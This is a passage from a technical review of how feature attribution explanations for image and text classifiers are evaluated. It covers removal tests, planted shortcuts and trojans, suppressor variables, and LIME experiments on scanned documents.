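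Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to do best because of its theoretical properties, and they treat results that match this expectation as a sign that their tests work. When the method failed on Swin-T, they looked for the fault in the method. They may be right, but Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that those properties don't guarantee informative attributions, so an expectation based on them is a poor standard for judging a test.

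More fundamentally, a retrained classifier is no longer the one being explained. Suppose a classifier sorts paperwork only by a small printed code, and an explanation correctly names the code. If the tester removes the code from every page and retrains, the new classifier can learn to recognise invoices by their layout. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct explanation fails ROAR. If the tester keeps only the code and retrains, the explanation passes. But an explanation that wrongly named the layout would also pass if tested this way, because a retrained classifier could learn to use the layout.

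These results depend on which cues in the pages predict their type, whereas faithfulness depends on which cues the original classifier used. Retraining only the final layer reduces the problem, since the frozen layers can't learn to detect a new cue. But they may already detect the layout, even if the original final layer didn't use it. So if accuracy stays high after the tester removes every listed feature and retrains, this shows only that something unlisted predicts the label, and the original classifier may not have relied on it.

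### Filling the gap with realistic content

Zhu and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and try to make the altered images realistic. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a realistic picture in many small steps. Their test, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and replace the others with noise.
2. Run the diffusion model to remove the noise, and reset the kept pixels to their original values after every step.
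3. In the last 5% of the steps, also push the new pixels in the direction that lowers the classifier's score for the original class.
4. Record the classifier's score for the finished picture, then repeat with fewer pixels kept.

A better explanation should keep the score high for longer. The third step addresses a weakness of earlier tests that used generated content, which is that the generator may put the removed evidence back. If the tester removes a dog's head, the body and collar make it obvious what is missing, and a good generator will supply a new head. The score then stays high, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the head didn't matter. With x for the picture and y for the original class, each late step follows

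∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y | x)

The first term makes the picture more realistic, and the second removes evidence for the class.

Zhu and colleagues tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured realism by how well a program could tell altered photographs from real ones, on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation). With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the program scored 0.90 on pictures from insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on those from FUD. It scored 0.71 on pictures made with ROAD's interpolation, so most of the improvement in realism doesn't require a diffusion model, which takes about four seconds per image.

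The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily under FUD as the tester removed more pixels. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, a measure of steadiness, which equals 1 when confidence falls at every step, rose from 0.22 to 0.69. Steadiness is desirable, but it doesn't show that the test ranks explanations correctly.

FUD's pictures are realistic partly because they resemble the originals. On an index where 1 means identical, their average similarity to the original photographs was 0.75, compared with 0.27 for insertion and deletion. When Zhu and colleagues removed half the pixels according to Integrated Gradients, the similarity was 0.95. A picture that nearly matches the original probably still contains most of the information that removal was meant to take away, though Zhu and colleagues count the similarity in FUD's favour. The problem may be smaller for superpixels, since a generator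 can restore scattered pixels from their neighbours more easily than a whole missing region.

The push against the original class also makes the result ambiguous, because the score may fall due to the push rather than the missing pixels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the push would amplify such effects if the test kept only unimportant pixels. This is one reason FUD removes pixels in only one order.

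Cai and colleagues also object that changing how removed features are filled in can make the test inconsistent with the explanation. If an explanation measures a region's effect relative to a black reference input, a test that fills the region with generated grass measures a different effect. Using black in the test too avoids the mismatch but brings back the off-distribution inputs.

### Replacing features with adversarial values

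Hsieh and colleagues take the replacement values from an adversarial copy of the input, which they make in ten steps that each move every value slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. They make the changes just large enough that replacing the whole input reduces accuracy to about chance. The tester then copies the adversarial values into the chosen features, once starting with the most important and once with the least important. This procedure, called AIM, needs no retraining or generator.

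They compared AIM with zeroing and interpolation on images, audio and recordings of brain activity. As one check, they ranked the features at random, which should leave no gap between the two removal orders. On images the gap was 0.000 for AIM, −0.001 for zeroing and 0.022 for interpolation. On brain recordings divided into time windows, it was 0.003 for AIM but 0.126 for zeroing. However, this check can't detect off-distribution damage. If the ranking is truly random, both removal orders are random too, so the average gap is zero even for a replacement that wrecks the input.

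Another check compared how the two removal orders ranked the attribution methods. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, but interpolation was more consistent for all three ImageNet networks. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a consistent test can still be biased.

AIM also measures something different from removal. Suppose a classifier computes 5x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 0.5 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2, so x₂ matters more under removal. But an adversarial change of 0.1 moves the score by 0.5 when made to x₁ and by 0.1 when made to x₂, so x₁ matters more under adversarial replacement. Zeroing therefore favours explanations that multiply the gradient by the feature's value, while adversarial replacement favours explanations based on the size of the gradient.

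The results for brain recordings fit this pattern. When the features were electrodes, Integrated Gradients had the largest gap of ten methods under zeroing, 0.50, but only 0.01 under AIM. Methods based on the absolute or squared gradient did best under AIM. Hsieh and colleagues attribute such differences to the bias of the older replacements. The linear example suggests that the differences could also arise because a classifier can depend heavily on a feature's current value without being sensitive to small changes in it.

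### Combining the two removal orders

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) looks for a measure that depends less on what replaces the removed features. Its measure, the symmetric relevance gain, combines the curve from removing the most influential features first with the curve from removing the least influential first.

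Suppose that removing k features does damage D(k) whichever features they are. Let T(k) be the further loss from the information in the k most influential features, and B(k) the further loss from the information in the k least influential. The two scores are then

f(x) − D(k) − T(k) and f(x) − D(k) − B(k)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves T(k) − B(k), so the damage cancels. When removed pixels were set to zero, removing the most important pixels first didn't distinguish Grad-CAM from a random ranking, but the gap between the two curves was 0.56 for Grad-CAM and about 0 for the random ranking. Blücher and colleagues tried 40 ways of filling in removed features and found that the combined measure ranked explanation methods consistently.

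The cancellation is only approximate if the damage depends on which features are missing. For example, if an explanation ranks one compact region highest and scattered background pixels lowest, the two removal orders damage the picture differently.

The combined measure also merges two claims that a user may need to keep separate. In the earlier four-feature example, explanation P had a deletion area of 6 and an insertion area of 7.5. When both tests use the same replacement, insertion produces the same inputs as removing the least important features first, so the gap is 1.5 for P and 1 for each of Q and R. P ranks first despite having the worst insertion area of the three, which makes it the wrong choice for someone who wants to know which features are enough to produce the score.

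Real explanations can show the same conflict. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM had the best insertion area (0.63) and the worst deletion area (0.165) of eleven methods on ResNet-50. Ranking the methods by the difference between the two areas would put Grad-CAM second and hide both extremes.

### Comparing different classifiers

Comparing removal-test scores across classifiers can be misleading even without off-distribution damage. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two classifiers that each add up contributions from four inputs. When all four inputs are 1, the contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first classifier, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both classifiers output 1, and these contributions are the correct attributions.

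Removing the first classifier's inputs from most to least important lowers the score by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, averaging 0.75. For the second classifier, the total drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, averaging 0.9. Both explanations are perfect, but the second looks more faithful because its classifier relies mostly on one input.

The score also depends on how the classifier combines its features. Another of their classifiers outputs 0.7 if either of the first two inputs is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. Its average drop ranges from 0.325 to 0.6, depending on the order of removal. If the classifier instead requires both inputs in each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst possible ranking for the second version scores higher than the best possible ranking for the first.

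Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest average drop that any order of removal can produce, and then calculating

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A value of 1 means that no other order would lower the classifier's score faster. An average drop of 0.72 becomes 0.88 for the first of the two additive classifiers and 0.67 for the second. Trying every order is impractical for more than about a dozen features, so the search extends only the most promising partial orders. The search took about a minute for a text of a hundred words or word pieces with BERT, a medium-sized language model. Classifiers trained on one news dataset needed a search 200 times as wide as the others.

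Edin and colleagues tested twelve text classifiers and eight attribution methods on five datasets. For short reviews, the highest possible average drop was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Normalising the scores changed the ranking of classifiers much more than that of attribution methods. On the news dataset, the rank correlation between raw and normalised results was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for attribution methods. They found eleven earlier studies that had compared raw scores across classifiers, and argue that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

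Normalisation doesn't remove the distortion caused by off-distribution inputs, because the search for the limits uses the same altered inputs as the test. It also can't detect an omitted feature, because the limits come from reordering only the listed features. A list that leaves out the main influence on the classifier can therefore still score 1.

### How much the ranking depends on the remedy

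For each kind of data, Hsieh and colleagues recorded which attribution method came out as the most faithful under each replacement:

| Data and features | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | SmoothGrad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Audio, waveform | Absolute gradient | Absolute Integrated Gradients | Absolute Integrated Gradients |
| Audio, time and frequency | Absolute SmoothGrad | Gradient | SmoothGrad |
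| Brain recordings, electrodes | SmoothGrad squared | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Brain recordings, time | SmoothGrad squared | Absolute gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
| Brain recordings, frequency | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad |

Interpolation and zeroing agree in four of the six rows, while adversarial replacement never agrees with either. Some of these differences are negligible. On images, the gap under adversarial replacement was 0.538 for SmoothGrad-CAM++ and 0.533 for Grad-CAM, a difference far smaller than the variation between datasets and networks. Other differences are large, as with audio divided by time and frequency, where the plain gradient's gap was 0.66 under interpolation, making it the best method, but 0.003 under adversarial replacement, no better than random.

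Hsieh and colleagues' gaps subtract the result for one removal order from the result for the other, as the symmetric relevance gain does. Combining the orders may therefore resolve disagreements between ordinary ways of filling in pixels, as Blücher and colleagues found, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement between filling in pixels and changing them adversarially.

Realistic filling reorders the methods just as much. Among Zhu and colleagues' eleven methods, ISA ranked first on insertion and tenth on FUD. Across all eleven, the rank correlation with FUD was about −0.02 for insertion and 0.23 for deletion. Insertion and deletion were also almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.05), so these figures don't show which test ranks the methods wrongly.

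Anyone who claims that one method is the most faithful should therefore state what replaced the removed features. The claim is more credible if the method also ranks first under replacements that work differently, though several tests could still share a bias. The researchers in these experiments didn't know which features the neural networks really used, so they couldn't check any test's ranking against them. Hsieh and colleagues name synthetic data with known relevant features as a next step.

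## Experiments on classifiers whose relevant features are known

Some researchers build or train a classifier so that they know which features it uses, then check whether explanations find those features.

### When every relevant feature is on the list

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a test on LIME in 2016. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell favourable reviews of books and DVDs from unfavourable ones, and restricted both kinds to at most ten words per review. One can read off which words such a simple classifier uses. LIME also listed ten words per review, and on average recovered over 90% of the words the classifier used. A cruder method, which deletes the most influential word and repeats until the prediction changes, did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

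The result shows that LIME can pick the right words out of a review. But these classifiers could use only the presence of words, which were also LIME's explanation features, so no relevant feature could be missing from those available to LIME. The measure also ignores irrelevant words in the explanation. If a classifier used six words and LIME's ten included all six, LIME recovered 100%, even though the other four were irrelevant.

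The same paper describes a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Superpixels can mark a snowy area, so an explanation built on them could show where the cue was. It could not distinguish snow from brightness, and the students supplied the word "snow" themselves.

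### Making sure that the classifier uses the planted feature

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the classifier is meant to use. Adding one to the training data doesn't guarantee that the classifier will rely on it. *AttributionLab* (2023) demonstrates this with a network trained on two images, one per class, each showing one shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It was still always right when shown only the edge shapes, but it was right only half the time when shown only the central shapes. An experimenter who had assumed that both shapes mattered would have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

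Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a similar flaw in an earlier experiment, in which each class of dog and bird photographs had its own background. A network trained on those photographs could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone or both, but the experimenters had counted only the background as a correct explanation.

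Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making every other feature useless for predicting the label. In their main experiment, they took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the new labels. They then altered part of every picture with one of the two labels, by adding a watermark or noise, blurring it, or changing its brightness or hue. A classifier that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. With 200 test pictures, the chance of guessing at least 95% of the labels correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches that accuracy must be using the alteration.

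They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these 70, they measured the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that fell inside the area where the alteration could appear. This share should be close to 100%. SHAP did best of the five methods, averaging 69%, but the area covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. The measure is somewhat harsh, because small errors of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. But the other methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, did worse, and none was reliable across all five alterations.

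The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If a network labels a picture "tern" because it has no watermark, LIME cannot test that reason by adding one, since its on/off features can only hide what is already there. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted an attribution as correct if it fell where a watermark would have been, though a heatmap that marks an empty corner would still puzzle most readers.

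They also made some alterations fainter without making them less useful to the network. This matters because people need explanations most for cues they can't see. For most methods and alterations, visibility had no consistent effect, although they had expected that LIME's segmentation might ignore faint alterations. The exception was SHAP, which found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones.

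In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels and replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The network exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Its attention weights, which are internal weights on words that researchers sometimes read as attributions, did not reveal this reliance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. By contrast, classifiers that first select some words and then predict from those alone selected almost exclusively articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, these classifiers often selected articles from the uninformative half too.

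### Shortcuts made of words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in real texts while leaving the rest of the task intact. They used two sets of film reviews and a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They added 20% more examples to each set, and these contained invented tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token counted only if a second one was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

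They then checked that the classifiers used these rules. On new texts in which the shortcut determined the label, classifiers trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without it were right half the time. Accuracy on the original task barely fell.

If the shortcut consists of k tokens, precision is the fraction of those tokens that appear among the k highest-ranked tokens. The table gives the results for long film reviews. BERT is the language model mentioned earlier, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word. "Gradient size" is the length of the gradient for each token, which doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the score.

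| Classifier | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
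| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

LIME's near-perfect results for a single token agree with the 2016 test, but its lower results for two tokens show that the test establishes little about more complicated rules. The best method also depends on the classifier, and results vary with a method's settings. Gradient size did well on BERT for all three shortcuts but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. For the ordered pair in BERT, LIME's precision rose from 0.44 with 100 altered texts to 0.70 with 1,000. The Integrated Gradients results for BERT use a mask token as the reference input. With a padding token instead, precision for the single-token shortcut fell from 0.99 to 0.28.

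An explanation can have a precision of 1 and still leave out part of the rule. In the ordered-pair test, the order of two tokens decides the label. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks both tokens at the top, even though a list of words doesn't show that their order matters. A developer who saw both tokens highlighted would know where to look but would still have to work out the rule. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that such highlights don't reveal how features interact. They limited the test to shortcuts made of words because word attributions suit such shortcuts, and they doubt that a person could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

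### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Developers usually don't know what the shortcut is, and may have no examples of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal to the images of one class, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They counted the classifier as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the signal's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class.

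They explained images containing the tag and compared each heatmap with one that marked only the tag. On their scale, 1 means identical, and values above 0.75 indicate strong similarity. A useful method's heatmaps should score high for the classifier that relies on the tag and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
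| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backprop filters out negative signals when computing the gradient. All four methods marked the tag both when the classifier relied on it and when the classifier was normal. For dogs, the plain gradient resembled the tag more closely in the normal case. A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the classifier relied on it.

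Some of these false alarms may be correct explanations. A classifier counts as normal if adding the tag seldom moves an image into the planted class, but the tag could still change its scores without changing the class. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* makes this point about a 2025 experiment that added coughs to recordings of emotional speech. The explanation gave some importance to a cough even for a classifier trained on the original recordings. The paper considers this reasonable because that classifier's scores did shift a little and its training recordings probably contained very few coughs.

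Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps from reliant and normal classifiers on images without the tag, which may be the only images a developer has. They conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning. Their numbers support this less clearly, since the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.32 to 0.42, which they describe as weak. The heatmaps therefore differed, but a developer has no normal classifier for comparison, and a different heatmap doesn't show what is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of classifiers with and without a shortcut, and concludes more hopefully that some methods may help to detect an unknown shortcut.

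In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4, whether or not participants had been warned that shortcuts were possible. Among participants who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and had not been warned, the median was 4 for the normal classifier and 3 for the one that relied on a shortcut. The heatmaps may have raised some suspicion, but 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. The median fell below 3 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests whether a classifier responds to a concept the user names.

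Explanations can also fail to reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut when the named concepts don't include it. Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference in TCAV's results for clinical concepts between X-ray classifiers that relied on a shortcut and normal ones. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers with increasingly reliable shortcuts and explained them with fixed lists of 26 concepts for faces and 103 for everyday scenes. The weights on real concepts should have shrunk as a classifier came to depend on the shortcut. For faces, one method's weights instead grew as the classifier's accuracy without the shortcut fell (correlation −0.84), and they were largest when the shortcut was perfectly reliable and that accuracy had collapsed. For scenes, the correlation was only −0.28 and not statistically significant, so the problem may depend on the data.

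Newer methods try to find shortcuts without the user having to name them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides every image into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings across a whole dataset and three models. Users therefore don't have to notice a pattern in individual heatmaps, but the method still only identifies locations. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but shouldn't matter. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for a given text, and later steps test these candidates on the classifier. Since a program can check word order or structure, the candidates can include properties that a list of words cannot express. The method can still miss a shortcut that the language model doesn't propose.

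Other recent experiments support the older findings about cues with a definite location. In the cough experiment, explanations located the planted coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied the share of dog pictures in a training set that had a coloured patch in the corner, from 0% to 100%. As the share grew, more of the highest attributions fell on the patch. Recent work also still finds false alarms. In *Feature salience* (2026), attribution methods highlighted a watermark whether it predicted the label, was unrelated to the label or had never appeared in training.

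### Properties without a location

Adebayo and colleagues blurred only the background of their images, so the blur has a location, unlike the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example. Yet every heatmap method did poorly at revealing it, and TCAV missed it even when given blur as the concept. A perfect heatmap would have marked the background, but a viewer would probably have concluded that the classifier relied on the scenery, because a heatmap's list of features contains regions but not their properties, such as blur.

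In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested properties that affect the whole picture. They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were everyday objects, such as forks, and four were styles. For example, redrawing a photograph with the texture of elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream" every time.

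Casper and colleagues evaluated 16 attribution methods, including LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values, on 100 pictures containing patches. They measured how well each method's map correlated with the patch's true position. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they included an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time, consistently beat the edge detector, though LIME and a few others did slightly better on average. They did not test attribution methods on the styles, because a style has no position to compare a map with.

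They also tested nine feature-synthesis methods, which construct pictures or patches that push the network towards a chosen answer, without needing any example of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the results and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Even with the best methods, people picked correctly less than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No method was generally successful when the trigger was a style.

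Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis does "more with less" than attribution. The comparison is indirect because they scored attribution maps by their correlation with a patch, and synthesised features by people's answers to multiple-choice questions. Those questions also included the right answer among the options, and a developer wouldn't have such a list. But feature synthesis can reveal a trigger that appears in none of the available pictures, which is a clear advantage over attribution methods, since they can only divide credit among the features of the picture they explain.

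The cough, patch and watermark experiments all involved cues with a location, so they don't overturn the poor results for blur and style.

### Features that help without predicting the label

In many of these tests, an explanation counts as wrong if it highlights a feature unrelated to the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) show in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a good classifier may still use such a feature. They call it a suppressor variable, because it helps the classifier remove irrelevant variation from another feature. Their example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, the classifier may need the patient's age to interpret a blood pressure reading.

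Suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that only the excess over this value predicts the disease. Suppose also that the excess is unrelated to age. The ideal score is then

pressure − 100 − age/2

The average patient is 50 years old, has a pressure of 125 and scores 0. A 30-year-old with the same pressure scores 10. Under the independent rule for filling in unknown features, SHAP attributes 10 to age and 0 to pressure, because this patient's pressure is average. Under the conditional rule, it attributes 5 to each if pressure and age follow bell curves. SHAP credits age under both rules, although age alone carries no information about the disease.

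Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods that can assign importance to suppressors in this way. They argue that this makes the methods unreliable for finding shortcuts, discovering scientific relationships or choosing treatments. They extend the criticism to removal tests, because removing age makes the classifier less accurate, so an explanation that highlights age passes the test.

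If faithfulness means accuracy about the classifier, however, the explanation should pass. Typing in an age of 50 instead of 30 lowers this patient's score from 10 to 0, as the attribution of 10 under the independent rule indicates. It would be a mistake to infer that young people are at greater risk. Haufe and colleagues would reply that people want explanations in order to make this kind of inference, and that even the phrase "uses a feature" is doubtful here. If the patient actually aged twenty years, normal pressure would rise by 10, and with the same excess the score would not change. The disagreement is about whether to consider a change in the number typed into the program or in the person it describes, a distinction that Janzing and colleagues also draw.

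A developer therefore can't tell from an attribution alone whether a feature is a shortcut, a real cause or a suppressor. If a hiring classifier gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be removing a sex difference from some other measurement. An alternative called Pattern relates each input separately to a linear model's output. In the blood-pressure example, it would give age an attribution of zero, because age and the score are uncorrelated. This correctly describes which inputs carry information about the disease, but doesn't show that a mistyped age would change the score.

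Suppressors are also easy to leave off a list of features. Someone who kept only the inputs that predict the disease on their own would drop age. If the software then held age at its actual value of 30, it would assign 0 to pressure and the entire score of 10 to the baseline, just as the earlier calculations included the influence of h in the baseline.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) confirmed in simulations that various methods give importance to suppressors. It also notes that the effect's size in practice is hard to estimate and may differ widely between applications. In photographs, lighting or weather could act as a suppressor. Before counting a highlighted feature as a false alarm, a tester should therefore change that feature and check whether the classifier's score changes.

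### Do planted features resemble learned ones?

Planted shortcuts are usually cleaner than real ones. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted had no other meaning and determined the label perfectly, and Zhou and colleagues made everything else in the picture useless for predicting the label. Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn trojans as especially strong associations, so trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults. A method that finds a planted patch may therefore miss a weaker cue that competes with many others. Failures are more informative than successes, since a method that misses a strong, isolated cue is unlikely to do better on a weak one. But Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear how much a failure on their benchmark counts against a method.

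Some natural shortcuts resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57%. LIME found this unplanted shortcut because single words were among the features chosen in advance. Identification codes in scanned documents are a similar case for images.

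Other natural shortcuts resemble the harder tests. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may mark one corner of the image, but it may also change the contrast or grain of the whole image, which would be closer to blur or a change of style.

Some researchers test explanations without planting features. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, combine four ordinary photographs into a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained, and expect positive attributions to fall on those two. This is more realistic because it uses features that the classifier learned by itself, but the right answer is less certain because the test assumes that the evidence for a class is mostly in the photographs of that class. If the classifier recognises sports cars partly by asphalt, and a photograph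 of a cat also shows asphalt, a faithful explanation would put some positive attribution on the cat photograph and score lower.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) compared tests of attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one dataset did not necessarily carry over to another. It left out a well-known test with planted objects because that test works only on its own dataset. Zhou and colleagues partly address this problem by recommending a "dry run" before explaining the real classifier, using a classifier trained on similar data and guaranteed to use a known feature. For example, a hospital worried that its classifier relies on which scanner took an image could randomise the diagnoses in a copy of its data, make the new labels depend only on the scanner, and train a classifier on the result. If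 the hospital's usual heatmaps don't reveal the scanner's influence on this classifier, their failure to reveal it on the real one gives no reason to think the real one ignores the scanner.

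## Experiments that change the explanation features

If only the list of explanation features changes, while the classifier and the input stay the same, any difference between two explanations comes from the list or from random variation in the sampling. Telnoff and colleagues ran this experiment on scanned documents.

### Superpixels, grids and text boxes on scanned documents

One study trained a single image network, a ResNet-50, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. It then used LIME to explain the network's outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. LIME always hid regions by painting them black and fitted the same kind of linear surrogate, so only the division of the page into regions changed. Two divisions came from the superpixel algorithms Quickshift and SLIC. Another used the boxes that a text-recognition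 program draws around text. A fourth was a plain grid of 16 cells, and the rest combined text boxes with a grid covering the remainder of the page.

To measure consistency, they ran LIME several times on the same page, with new random alterations each time, and correlated the resulting rankings of the regions. A value of 1 means every run gave the same ranking.

| Division of the page | Rank consistency | Local fit (R²) | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
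|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
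| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did better than both superpixel algorithms on all four measures. Quickshift, LIME's default, did worst on consistency and insertion. Its insertion score was almost the same as its low deletion score, although a good ranking should score low on deletion and high on insertion. Both tests replaced missing regions with black, so insertion is equivalent to removing the least important regions first. The network's confidence therefore fell about equally fast whichever end of the ranking the test started from, which suggests that the ranking carried almost no information.

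Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to regions that match a document's structure, but their table only partly supports this. The plain grid is drawn without regard to where the text is, yet it gave the most consistent rankings and the second-best insertion score. They also found that consistency falls as the number of regions grows, because the surrogate has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of altered pages. Text boxes may therefore do better partly because there are fewer of them. In the text, they report a deletion score of 0.389 for the plain grid and infer that coarse cells mix useful text with background. The score in the table is 0.126, which is still four times the score for text boxes, so it supports the inference, but less strongly.

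The experiment also tested whether explanations reveal a known shortcut, the small identification codes printed on many of these pages. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. Explanations using text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of them, but those using SLIC superpixels ranked it among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so someone looking at the highlighted superpixels would not have noticed the code.

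This comparison could not have favoured SLIC, because it includes only pages on which the text boxes had already ranked the code first. It also doesn't show that the network relied on the code on those pages. Erasing the code and recording the change in the score would have shown whether it did.

Separate evidence shows that such networks do use the codes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found codes on 92% of the pages. A classifier given only information about the codes sorted 69% of pages correctly, compared with about 6% for guessing. They also trained ResNet-50 networks, whose average accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.7% when they erased the codes from the test pages. Four vision-language models not trained on the collection became slightly more accurate on the erased pages, so the erasure had not made the pages harder to classify.

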